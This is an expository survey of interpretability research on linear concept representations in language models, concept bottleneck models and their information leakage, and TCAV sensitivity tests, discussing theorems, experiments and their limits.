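### What next-token prediction recovers

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, ask what a language model must represent if it predicts text well. They suppose that hidden concepts z generate both the text so far, x, and the next token, y:

p(x, y) = Σ p(z) p(x | z) p(y | z),

where the sum runs over every combination of concept values. Their theorem concerns the last-layer activation h:

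h ≈ A [log p(z | x)] + b.

The bracket is a list of log-probabilities with one entry per combination. The list has four entries for two yes-or-no concepts, such as "French" and "plural", and more than a million for twenty. A and b are the same for all texts.

The theorem assumes that all concepts are discrete, such as a topic or a verb tense, though they may depend on one another in any way. Once the concepts are known, the text must give no further information about the next token. The trained model's predictions must equal the true next-token probabilities. If h has d entries, there must be d + 1 tokens whose unembedding rows u₀, …, u_d give d linearly independent differences uⱼ − u₀, which is almost certain for weights that start out random. Finally, given the text and the next token, the most likely combination of concepts must have probability 1 − ε, with ε close to zero.

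The proof begins with Bayes' rule, which gives, for every combination z,

log p(y | x) = log p(z | x) + log p(y | z) − log p(z | x, y).

Averaging the right side over z with weights p(z | y) leaves the left side unchanged. By the softmax formula, the left side is u_y · h minus a term that is the same for all tokens. Subtracting the equation for token y₀ from the one for token yⱼ removes that term:

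(uⱼ − u₀) · h = Σ [p(z | yⱼ) − p(z | y₀)] log p(z | x) + constant − remainder.

The d tokens give d such equations, and because the differences uⱼ − u₀ are independent, one can solve them for h. Apart from the remainder, the solution is the linear formula in the theorem.

Two more conditions are there to make the remainder vanish. The distributions p(z | yⱼ) and p(z | y₀) must be very similar, with a distance much smaller than 1/|log ε|. And for every combination z, log p(z | x, yⱼ) and log p(z | x, y₀) may differ by at most δ, with δ shrinking to zero. This last condition is much stronger than it looks. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two logarithms is

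log [p(yⱼ | z) / p(y₀ | z)] − (uⱼ − u₀) · h.

The first term does not depend on the text, so if the whole expression stays within δ of zero, (uⱼ − u₀) · h can vary by at most 2δ between texts. As the remainder goes to zero, the concept term therefore stops varying too. The equation with the remainder is exact, but the proof does not show that the remainder is small compared with the concept term. Experiments are needed to determine whether the linear formula is a good approximation for real models.

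If a model represents concepts linearly, there is good reason to expect linear probes to work. Two texts that differ only in whether they are French would have activations that differ along one fixed direction, the writing direction for "French". A linear classifier could then separate the texts in such pairs.

The theorem does not match directions to named human concepts, because A is unknown and the assumptions do not require z to represent human concepts. For example, z could be the entire text. That choice is discrete, satisfies the equation for p(x, y), and is determined exactly by the text, but it is not a concept in the ordinary sense. Someone still has to provide examples of French to find the direction for "French".

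Liu and colleagues first tested the theory in simulations. They drew yes-or-no concepts from random causal graphs, scrambled them into observed bits and trained a small network to predict one bit from the others. A linear classifier recovered the concepts from the network's features more accurately when there were more observed bits, because more bits determine the concepts better. This also worked with four to eight concepts and with sparser or denser graphs.

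The language-model experiments used 27 concepts defined by word pairs, such as "actor" and "actress" or "April" and "avril". The differences within the pairs gave a writing direction for each concept, and logistic regression gave a reading direction. The experiments then compared every writing direction with every reading direction by taking their dot product, with all directions scaled to length 1. The theory predicts high values when both directions belong to the same concept and low values otherwise. This pattern appeared in Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models. It persisted when separate halves of the word pairs supplied the two kinds of direction, and a control with shuffled labels did not account for it. Eight further concepts, including authentic versus fake, gave similar results.

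This is good evidence of linear structure but weak evidence for the log-probability formula. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016, so low values between different concepts are unsurprising. A classifier that separates two groups also tends to point along the difference between their averages, whatever produced that difference. The proof, like others that rely on the softmax formula, covers only the last layer.

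### Undoing the mixture

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, shorten the list of log-probabilities by treating each concept separately, so twenty yes-or-no concepts need 40 entries instead of about a million. This requires the text alone to nearly determine every concept, which makes the probability of a combination close to the product of the separate probabilities. The activation is still a linear mixture of these log-probabilities, and the method is meant to undo the mixing without labels.

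Many ways of unmixing an activation rebuild it equally well, so Liu, Gao and colleagues add the assumption that only a few concepts are present in any one text. Their network resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses a different penalty. A sparse autoencoder's penalty pushes its coordinates towards zero. In their network the coordinates represent log-probabilities, and a log-probability of zero means that the concept is certainly present. They therefore apply the penalty to an approximate exponential of each coordinate, which represents the probability itself. Mathematical results on sparse mixtures guarantee a unique answer, up to permutation and scaling, under certain conditions. Liu, Gao and colleagues do not show that language-model activations meet these conditions.

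They tested the method on five models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each of the same 27 concepts, they measured how well the best-matching coordinate correlated with the output of a labelled probe. The average was about 0.70–0.80 for the best version of their method and 0.60–0.70 for sparse autoencoders. The gap may depend on the scoring, because Liu and colleagues had earlier reported 0.76 for one of the same types of sparse autoencoder on Pythia-2.8B after taking the exponential of its coordinates. On 113 classification datasets with 4 to 128 training examples, classifiers trained on the new coordinates often outperformed classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder coordinates, but the differences were not statistically significant.

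Another way to separate concepts is to study what changes between two texts. A description of a pretty pink matte frame and one of an ugly grey metallic frame differ in three properties, but both frames may be round. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) trains a linear encoder and decoder on the differences between such pairs of activations and limits the average number of coordinates that change. It assumes that activations are a linear function of the concepts z, h = Az, rather than deriving this from next-token prediction.

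A small case shows why the limit helps. Suppose half the pairs change only the belly and half only the crown, so that one true concept changes per pair. If a method used "belly plus crown" and "crown" as its coordinates, a change of crown would move both, and the average would rise to 1.5. Joshi and colleagues prove that every mixture except a reordering or rescaling raises the average, under three conditions:

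- The varying concepts have linearly independent writing directions, so there cannot be more of them than there are dimensions.
- For each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must between them change all the others.
- The sizes of the changes must vary continuously. If belly and crown always changed by equal amounts, "belly minus crown" would stay at zero and a mixture could look simpler than the truth.

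The pairs don't need concept labels, and several concepts may change at once, but the guarantee requires the limit to equal the true average number of changes.

On Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, they measured how well the learned coordinates correlated with concept labels, with 1 as a perfect score. GemmaScope is a set of sparse autoencoders that others had trained on much more data:

| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Labelled probe |
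|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs with correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The new method's largest advantage is on the word pairs, which Joshi and colleagues constructed to suit the theory. On the other four datasets, labelled probes did better than the new method, which barely beat GemmaScope on two of them. In a steering test, a direction for turning English into French was learned from words for occupations and also worked on words for household objects. Joshi and colleagues present these experiments as a check on the theorem and do not claim that their method is better in general.

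Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, let people choose the concepts by selecting data. They suppose that a hidden vector v produces each photograph through a function f, which may be highly non-linear but must not lose information. A concept is a direction a in the hidden space, and a · v is its value. Someone then collects ordinary photographs and a set selected for, say, dark red objects. People select imperfectly, so a photograph's chance of inclusion depends on how far a · v is from the target value t:

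p_selected(v) ∝ p(v) q(t − a · v).

Dividing by p(v) leaves only q, which depends on the concept alone. The unknown function f also cancels, because it changes both densities by the same factor. A classifier trained to distinguish selected photographs from ordinary ones estimates this ratio directly from the pixels, which makes it possible to recover the concept from the data without recovering all of v.

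n + 2 sufficiently varied datasets are enough to recover n concepts with independent directions. Related methods that recover every hidden variable usually need at least as many datasets as v has dimensions. The datasets determine each concept's value only up to a shift and a scale, and if people select for several concepts at once, the order of those concepts is also uncertain. The rest of v remains unknown, and whoever selected the data supplies the concepts' names.

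Tests on real models support the geometry more than the recovery theorem. The conference version, *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, reports that in CLIP's embeddings of simple 3D shapes, images with the same concept value lie approximately on a flat surface, as the definition requires. In an experiment on Llama, Rajendran and colleagues assumed that the model already encodes truth linearly and replaced a steering vector with a steering matrix. The change improved Llama's answers on TruthfulQA, but the experiment did not test whether selected data can recover an unknown concept.

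### An argument from architecture

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) offer an explanation that does not assume hidden concepts behind the text. Attention in a transformer copies information between tokens by multiplying activations by matrices, and the unembedding is also a matrix. They argue that any property a model passes on through one of these linear steps must occupy the same subspace in every context.

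Let M be the matrix of the linear step, and suppose a weighted sum of its outputs, with weights φ, depends only on the property's value. Then φ · Mh = (Mᵀφ) · h, so w = Mᵀφ is a reading direction that works in every context. The activations h for two contexts with the same value can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The definition of a property that the model can pass on already requires such a φ to exist, so the theorem does not show that any particular concept is linearly readable.

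It also does not determine the writing direction, which weakens the next step. Saurez and colleagues claim that the activation of the word "France" points along the direction that represents France elsewhere, for instance in "the country of the Eiffel Tower". But the word's activation must also encode that the word is a noun and names a country. In practice, they subtract the average activation of all the country names from the word's activation before using it.

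The argument makes the testable prediction that a model's answers need not be linearly readable if its output layer is non-linear. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer with a non-linear output layer to divide numbers modulo 97. In one run it reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In other runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. Training alone therefore does not guarantee linear readability. This limits how far the argument extends to middle layers, because the layers that read from them also contain non-linear steps.

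If the claim about "France" is right, class names should be able to classify descriptions without any labelled examples. In Llama 3 8B, this worked for 83% of descriptions of five countries and 84% of descriptions of six animal groups, but only 52% for six emotions. In GPT-2 small, the figures were 38%, 25% and 17%, and the last is no better than guessing. Each figure comes from the best of the model's many attention heads, which makes the results look somewhat better than they are.

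### Uncertain texts, linked concepts and wrong lists

Real texts often don't determine every concept. Suppose a letter was written either in Paris in French or in Berlin in German, with equal probability. Each city and each language then has a probability of one half, and multiplying these gives "Paris, in German" a probability of one quarter, although the text rules it out. Concept Component Analysis treats the concepts separately, so its list of log-probabilities cannot express the link between city and language. The longer list in the 2025 theorem can express it, but that theorem also requires ε to be small.

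Liu and colleagues tried to check this requirement on real activations, but their check gives little evidence that it holds. They scaled the outputs of their 27 probes to add up to 1 and used one minus the largest as an estimate of ε. The estimate was above 0.74 for 95% of the examples, whereas the theorem requires a value near zero. They still concluded that the remainder is negligible, because |log ε| times the distance between the concept distributions was at most 0.09. That product is small largely because ε is large. With ε = 0.01 and the same distance, it would be 1.35. There is also no reason for the probabilities of the 27 concepts to add up to 1, since a word can be both French and plural.

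Correlated concepts are less of a problem, as long as one sometimes varies without the other. Sparse shift autoencoders did well on correlated word pairs, but each of those pairs changed only one concept. In Rajendran and colleagues' account, a correlation between bellies and reeds is part of p(v) and cancels from the ratio, but only if the people selecting the photographs respond to the belly alone.

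A method can also assume the wrong number of concepts. Joshi and colleagues' theorem requires knowing how many concepts vary. This is unrealistic for ordinary text, so in their language-model experiments they used as many coordinates as the activation has entries. When they increased the number of coordinates beyond the true number of concepts, the match with the true concepts fell substantially but steering became more accurate, so successful steering is poor evidence that a method has found the true concepts.

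Finally, a human concept may not be one of the hidden variables. Rajendran and colleagues point out that people can invent any number of concepts, which almost certainly do not coincide with the factors that generated the data. For example, whether a bird is endangered might depend on its species and where it lives. A method could recover both variables perfectly and still have no coordinate for "endangered". *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* extends its theory to concepts that depend on a group of variables, which means fitting each name to several coordinates at once.

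## Models that must predict through named concepts

A developer can build human concepts into a network from the start instead of searching for them after training. A concept bottleneck model first scores every concept on a fixed list and then predicts the class from those scores alone. People can read the scores and correct them. However, a score can match its concept and still carry other information, and training often rewards the model for using that information.

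### From image to concepts to class

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes the basic design. An encoder g turns an input x into concept scores, and a classifier f turns the scores into a class, so the prediction is f(g(x)). The encoder can be a large neural network, but the classifier is usually a single linear layer, so people can see how much each concept counts towards each class. Each training image needs a class label and a label for every concept. In CUB, the usual test set, each photograph shows one of 200 bird species and has 112 yes-or-no labels for attributes such as wing colour.

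Independent training fits the encoder to the concept labels and the classifier to the true concepts, so the classifier never sees the encoder's mistakes. Sequential training fits the encoder first and then fits the classifier to the encoder's scores. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

λ × (concept error) + (class error).

With λ = 0, joint training produces an ordinary network whose concept names mean nothing. On CUB, joint training misclassified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 24.0% for independent and 24.3% for sequential training. Joint training adapts the concept scores to the class labels, which can improve accuracy but can also lead the scores to encode information beyond their named concepts.

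Knab and colleagues use a photograph of a living room to show how a user can correct a concept score by hand. The model gives "bed" a score of 0.8. The user sees that there is no bed and sets the score to 0, and the classifier then predicts "living room" without retraining. Users can also change scores to explore hypothetical cases, such as what the model would predict if the room were darker.

Many models pass the classifier unbounded scores instead of probabilities, so certainty that a concept is present or absent would correspond to a score of plus or minus infinity. In practice, people replace the score with the 95th percentile of its usual values if the concept is present and the 5th percentile if it is absent (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*).

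The design assumes that the image adds no information about the class once the concepts are known. A short list of concepts usually violates this assumption. When two species share every listed attribute, the classifier can tell them apart only if the concept scores contain information that is not on the list.

### Adding a bottleneck to a finished network

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) freezes a trained network and fits only a concept map c = Wh to its activations h, followed by a new classifier that predicts from c. The rows of W can be probes fitted to labelled examples or, for CLIP, the text embeddings of the concept names.

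If the concept list is incomplete, a second predictor can work directly from the activation. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) writes this as one classifier that takes c and h together as input. This preserves the original accuracy but weakens the bottleneck, because h contains everything in c and the classifier could ignore the concepts.

Few tasks come with concept-labeled images. Some developers therefore fit W on a separate dataset with concept annotations, such as Broden, and then apply it to the task. Others use a vision-language model to label the task's images. Label-free bottleneck models use CLIP's similarity between an image and a phrase as the label. VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text, and counts a concept as present if the detector finds it with enough confidence. A language model can also write the concept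 list, so people don't have to supply the concepts or the labels.

### Why random concepts can work

Good class accuracy is weak evidence for any of these maps, since random rows with arbitrary names can achieve it too. To derive the classifier that undoes such rows, Schmalwasser and colleagues write activations in a flat subspace of m dimensions as h = Uz, where the columns of U span the subspace and z contains m coordinates. A matrix P of random numbers with at least m rows gives the scores

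c = Ph = PUz.

The columns of PU are almost certainly independent, so its pseudo-inverse recovers z, and therefore the activation:

h = U(PU)⁺c.

If the original network computes its class scores as Vh, a linear classifier with weights VU(PU)⁺ computes exactly the same scores from c.

For example, suppose every activation has the form (s, t, s + t), and the network uses the third entry as its score for a species. Someone picks the row (1, −1, 2) at random and names it "yellow belly", then picks (2, 1, 0) and names it "black crown". The concept scores are 3s + t and 2s + t. Twice the crown score minus the belly score is s + t, so a classifier that uses only these two scores can reproduce the original exactly. Because the belly score has a negative weight, a yellow belly appears to count against the species, although neither score has anything to do with bellies or crowns.

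Real activations probably lie near a curved surface rather than a flat one, but a theorem about random projections still applies. The number of random rows needed to approximately preserve all distances grows in proportion to m, but only with the logarithm of the number of entries in h. It also grows with the surface's curvature and the required precision. The theorem does not give the number for any particular network. If the surface is curved, undoing the projection may take a non-linear classifier.

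Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore tested random rows on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using activations from one of CLIP's image networks and a linear classifier. As they added rows, classification accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck, and a linear decoder reconstructed the activations more accurately. Bottlenecks with concepts from Broden, the knowledge database ConceptNet or GPT-3 did only marginally better than the same number of random rows. Results were similar on three other datasets, including CUB.

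Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, make a related point with even simpler algebra. If the classifier is linear with weights F, then

F(Wh) = (FW)h,

so the two steps amount to one linear classifier on the activation. A short concept list still limits FW, because its rank cannot exceed the number of concepts. With a long list, this limit may have no effect. Linear bottlenecks reached over 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes when the "concepts" were random strings, and did so again with terms from Roman law.

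Tapli and colleagues propose an encoder with two linear layers separated by a ReLU, trained to reproduce a vision-language model's concept scores. The ReLU prevents the layers' matrices from merging into one, but the scores may still contain information that their names don't suggest. A vision-language model's scores for random strings are arbitrary projections of its image embedding, and a classifier may still be able to extract the class from them. Tapli and colleagues also recommend routinely comparing relevant concepts with irrelevant ones, which would expose the problem whether or not the encoder is linear.

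### Concepts learned from different images

A concept map can be accurate on the images used to fit it and fail on the task. Schmalwasser and colleagues limit the damage with a bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

task error ≤ auxiliary error + ½d + Ω + λ.

These are average absolute errors in the concept scores. The term d measures how different the two sets of activations are, Ω accounts for the limited number of samples, and λ is the combined error of the best single concept map for both datasets.

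To estimate d, they train a classifier to tell auxiliary activations from task activations. If its error rate is ε, then d is about 2(1 − 2ε). A classifier that guesses at random gives d = 0, and a perfect one gives d = 2. When d = 2, the bound adds 1 to the error, so it is useless for a yes-or-no concept, where the error can never exceed 1. The estimate is therefore more useful for comparing auxiliary datasets than for guaranteeing that one is good enough.

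Schmalwasser and colleagues treat λ as negligible because a concept such as "striped" means the same thing in both datasets. This shared meaning makes the same labelling rule correct for both, but a linear map may be unable to express that rule.

They tested the estimate on Elements, a set of artificial images whose objects have known shapes, colours and textures. They trained a network on images with several objects, froze it, and added bottlenecks for a new task with one object per image and 36 classes. Across four datasets of concept examples, the estimated d correlated above 0.9 with the actual change in concept error. In a similar comparison of CUB and Broden, the correlation was above 0.85. Calculating d requires no concept labels for the task images, so developers can use it before deciding whether to pay for labels.

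Elements also reveals how much a trained classifier can hide. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared it with an oracle rule, which assigns classes in the way that would be correct if the concept scores were correct:

| Concept examples or labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Trained classifier | Oracle rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
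| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Out-of-distribution images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Task images, 25% of labels flipped at random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Task images, CLIP labels | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Task images, DINOv3 labels | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Task images, Grounding DINO labels | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained classifier was almost perfect in every case. When the concept map was fit to out-of-distribution examples, it was right 98% of the time on similar images, but applying the correct rule to its scores on the task gave the right class only 21% of the time. The trained classifier had learned to use the scores in some other way. With Grounding DINO's labels, the correct rule barely beat guessing, which is right about 3% of the time.

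Concept accuracy alone would not have revealed this, since Grounding DINO's map scored 0.85. Each image shows only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent and a map that rarely detects anything is usually right. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the detector often missed the concepts, probably because it had learned from natural photographs. By contrast, with images in which all objects shared the concept, concept accuracy was only 0.70 but the oracle rule worked almost perfectly. The fitted directions were close to the reference directions, so the scores probably ranked the concepts correctly but had the wrong cut-offs.

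### Which label errors matter

A concept map can survive many wrong labels if the errors are of the right kind. For one concept, let t be the list of true labels and t + δ the labels from a vision-language model. The least-squares row is (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀt with the true labels, so the errors change it by

(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀδ.

The change is zero if the errors are uncorrelated with every entry of the activation. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that the same condition applies to logistic regression and related methods. Once training on the wrong labels reaches its optimum, the gradient of the loss on the true labels is proportional to the average of δh. If that average is zero, the map is also optimal for the true labels. The average is not zero if, for instance, the labelling model reports a boat whenever the image contains water, because the activations also encode water.

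Schmalwasser and colleagues use random flips as their example of harmless errors, although flips strictly violate the condition. If 25% of the labels are flipped, the average error is +0.25 where the concept is absent and −0.25 where it is present, so the errors depend on the concept. But with labels of 0 and 1, the flips only change the expected least-squares score from s to 0.25 + 0.5s. The new score is above one half exactly when the old one was, so every yes-or-no decision stays the same. On Elements, the map agreed with 75% of its noisy labels, about the best possible, and with 98% of the true ones.

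Yet the rows of this map were almost perpendicular to reference directions fitted to the true labels, with an average cosine of 0.02. The paper does not explain how this is compatible with 98% accuracy, but the least-squares formula suggests a possible reason. The matrix (HᵀH)⁻¹ is largest along the directions in which activations vary least, so label noise changes the rows most along those directions, where changes have the least effect on the scores. For example, suppose the clean row has length 1, and noise adds a weight of 50 along a perpendicular direction in which activations vary by 0.001. The cosine between the clean and noisy rows is then 0.02, but the scores change by only about 0.05.

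The fitting method may also affect the cosines. The maps trained on labels from CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO were fitted by a similar procedure and had cosines of 0.02–0.05, although their concept accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.85. The maps fitted to auxiliary data with concept activation vectors had cosines of 0.47–0.97. A fairer comparison would correlate the scores that two rows give on real images, because weights along directions in which activations hardly vary would then have little effect.

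The errors of all three labelling models correlated with the activations, with an average absolute correlation of 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that Grounding DINO is preferable by this criterion, but it did by far the worst under the oracle rule. The average correlation is therefore a poor basis for choosing a labelling model.

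### Measuring leakage

A concept score can leak extra information even when it classifies the concept perfectly. Suppose a test set has four species, two of which have yellow bellies. The model's "yellow belly" score is always 0.9 for one of these species and 0.8 for the other, and 0.2 and 0.1 for the two without yellow bellies. A cut-off at 0.5 classifies every belly correctly, but the exact score also identifies the species.

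*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage with mutual information, I(a; b), which is the average number of bits that a reveals about b. A concept score ĉ leaks information about the class y if I(ĉ; y) is larger than I(c; y), where c is the true concept label. A score can also leak information about another concept. For instance, a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) is correlated with its stage (how far the cancer has spread), but doctors assess the two separately, so a "grade" score that partly encodes stage could mislead them.

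Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, use this measure for class information:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)).

H(y) is the uncertainty about the class before anything is known. The result is averaged over the concepts. In the example, H(y) is 2 bits, the true belly label gives 1 bit of information about the class and the exact score gives 2, so the leakage is 0.5. The measure is computed for each concept separately, so it misses class information that appears only when several scores are combined.

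Evidence of leakage came soon after the first bottleneck models. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) describes models with a single concept. The jointly trained models predicted their target with far less error than a classifier that received the true concept, so their concept scores must have contained other information. Models trained independently or sequentially performed about as well as that classifier.

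Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the kind of leakage in the species example, but usually lowers accuracy. A model with rounded scores is said to have a hard bottleneck, as opposed to a soft one that keeps the fractions. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes a compromise that treats the scores as probabilities, draws several random lists of zeros and ones from them, and averages the resulting predictions.

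Alshami and colleagues confirm that soft bottlenecks leak more than hard ones, and that hard ones can be difficult to train. They also found that a model with high concept accuracy can still have leakage and weak grounding. Grounding is weak when the image regions that influence a concept score often lie outside the part of the object that the concept describes. A "wing colour" score might depend on the background, for example. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the Elements bottleneck leaked even with perfect concept accuracy, because its trained classifier used additional information in the scores.

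Another test replaces all the concept scores with the true concepts. If the class predictions get worse, the classifier was relying on information that the true concepts do not contain. Parisini and colleagues point out that a leaky model may still respond well to corrections, so good performance on this test does not rule out leakage. They prefer to measure leakage with mutual information, partly because an older measure gives substantial leakage scores even to independently trained hard bottlenecks, which they regard as free of leakage by construction.

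### Penalising the extra information

Almudévar and colleagues argue that concept bottleneck models never had a bottleneck. Training requires each score to predict its concept, but not to exclude other information. A score that encoded the entire image would still satisfy the concept loss.

Their remedy penalises the information that a score contains about the image beyond its concept, I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ), where zⱼ is the score for concept j. For yes-or-no concepts, this becomes a pull towards two fixed values. Apart from constants, training minimises

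class error + β × (concept error) + γ Σ (zⱼ − target)²,

where the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Training also adds random noise to the scores, so small deviations from the targets become unreliable carriers of extra information. To correct a concept by hand, a user sets its score to one of the two targets, which the classifier already knows from training.

To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties of the images off the concept list. They measured how much the scores reduced the uncertainty about these properties beyond what the true concepts revealed. The table compares ordinary bottleneck models with the strongest penalty:

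| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary → penalised | Class accuracy, ordinary → penalised |
|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% → 0.0% | 99.9% → 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% → 17.6% | 73.8% → 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% → 2.4% | 77.6% → 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% → 0.7% | 91.1% → 88.7% |

In MPI3D and Shapes3D, two image datasets of simple objects, the task was to identify an object's shape from concepts that carry little information about shape. The ordinary models' near-perfect accuracy therefore had to come from leakage, so its collapse under the penalty is what should happen. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the penalty barely reduced leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely remains difficult on varied images. The penalty lowered concept accuracy on the three photographic datasets by at most half a percentage point.

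Correcting concepts by hand also became more reliable. With ordinary bottlenecks, correcting many concepts sometimes increased class errors, because replacing a concept's score also erased extra information the classifier was using. Models with a weak or medium penalty benefited most from corrections, especially when users corrected only some concepts.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, propose a different penalty, which applies to all the information the concept scores contain about the image. They report less leakage and, in most cases, higher accuracy. For a jointly trained soft bottleneck, class accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7% on CUB and from 79.7% to as much as 86.0% on aPY, another set of photographs with attribute labels. An unrestricted network reached 86.6% on aPY. Results on AwA2 were mixed.

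The two penalties have different targets, which may explain why Galliamov and colleagues found gains where Almudévar and colleagues found losses. Galliamov and colleagues' objective still rewards scores for containing information about the class, including information that the true concepts would not provide. Their penalty may improve accuracy by reducing overfitting, as other forms of regularisation do. Higher accuracy alone therefore does not show that a model relies more on its named concepts.

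### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing all leakage would make most bottleneck models useless in practice. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. For example, a model that must recognise reptiles without a concept for scales can either use information outside its concept list or make avoidable mistakes.

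Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model's representation can be split into a part for the named concepts and a remainder R that meet two conditions. The remainder must supply what the concepts C leave out about the class Y:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

where X is the image. The information about each named concept must also sit in the part that a correction changes. Otherwise, the classifier could read an uncorrected copy of the concept from the remainder.

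To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that measures the class error when the true labels replace all concept scores. The classifier then learns to use correct concepts, and the remainder only needs to carry the information they leave out. Minimising this term provably meets the condition on the remainder, provided that the corrections already affect the right part of the representation. There is no such proof for the other condition, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that it tends to follow because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and copying a concept into the remainder would be needlessly complicated.

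The main experiment used only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. A hybrid model with 22 concept scores and 500 unnamed numbers, trained with the new term, identified 73.31% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.61% for an independently trained bottleneck without the unnamed numbers. Their concept scores were about equally good, with AUROCs of 93.65% and 93.90%. The hybrid model also responded well to corrections, whereas a similar model trained without the new term hardly responded.

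Espinosa Zarlenga compared how the two models' linear classifiers used the concepts. For each species, the hybrid model's five most heavily weighted concepts included, on average, 4.31 of the independent model's top five. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting values shared 4.45. Without the new term, the hybrid model shared only 2.01 with the independent model. By this measure, the leaky hybrid model uses the named concepts much as the strict independent model does.

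The comparison does not show how much of a prediction comes from those concepts. Five large weights can matter less than 500 small ones combined, and the hybrid model's advantage of nearly 26 percentage points shows that the unlisted information matters a lot. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that with an incomplete list even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. The second claim is too strong, because in an independently trained hard bottleneck the listed concepts completely determine the class prediction, even if they describe the birds incompletely and the prediction is often wrong.

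How much leakage is acceptable therefore depends on what people want from the model. A radiologist who wants to tell a model about bone spurs before it reads an X-ray benefits from its higher accuracy and its response to corrections. Someone checking whether a bird classifier relies on reeds needs a stricter model, because the 500 unnamed numbers could encode the reeds. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a concern but considers them a problem of neural networks in general.

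## Testing whether a model uses a mapped concept

In a strict bottleneck model, the classifier receives only the concept scores. In an ordinary network, a probe can read a concept correctly from an activation even if the later layers use other parts of that activation. Testing whether those layers use the concept requires changing it in the activation, or at least calculating what a change would do.

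### Why a readable concept may go unused

In the bird classifier that relies on reeds, a probe can detect "yellow belly" even though g · φ = 0, where g is the row of last-layer weights for a species and φ is the concept's writing direction. Training doesn't force a network to discard information it doesn't use, and in a language model, information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it.

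A probe can also find a concept from the words alone, before a model has computed anything about it. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, replaced a language model's activations with static word vectors, which are the same in every context, and averaged them over the words in a name. Linear probes on these averages explained 50–59% of the variance in the coordinates of places and 42–57% of the variance in the years when historical figures died. Probes on Llama-2-7B reached about 87% and 78%, but most of their advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. A probe may succeed just because Australian place names occur near other Australian words in text, and such success is no evidence that the model uses anything like a map.

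### Sensitivity to a concept direction

The mildest test uses derivatives and leaves the network unchanged. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced it for image classifiers as TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". To find out whether the "zebra" score depends on stripes, they collect photographs of striped things and random photographs, and train a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two sets. Its weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept direction v. If f(h) is the zebra score as a function of the activation, the sensitivity for one photograph is

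S = ∇f(h) · v.

S is the change in the score per unit of movement along v, for a very small movement. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

Two sets of random photographs would also produce a direction, so the score needs a comparison. Kim and colleagues refit v with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) compares the concept's scores with the scores of directions fitted to pairs of random sets. These random scores usually average close to 0.5. In two widely used classifiers, Kim and colleagues found that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

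The TCAV score counts only the sign of S, so a derivative of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10. The sign can also be unstable. If f is linear, its gradient is the same for every photograph, so the score is always 0 or 1. If the concept has no effect, S is close to zero and its sign depends on noise in v, so refitting v can flip the score. According to *α-TCAV* (2026), counting signs this way can cause large variance, which in some cases never vanishes.

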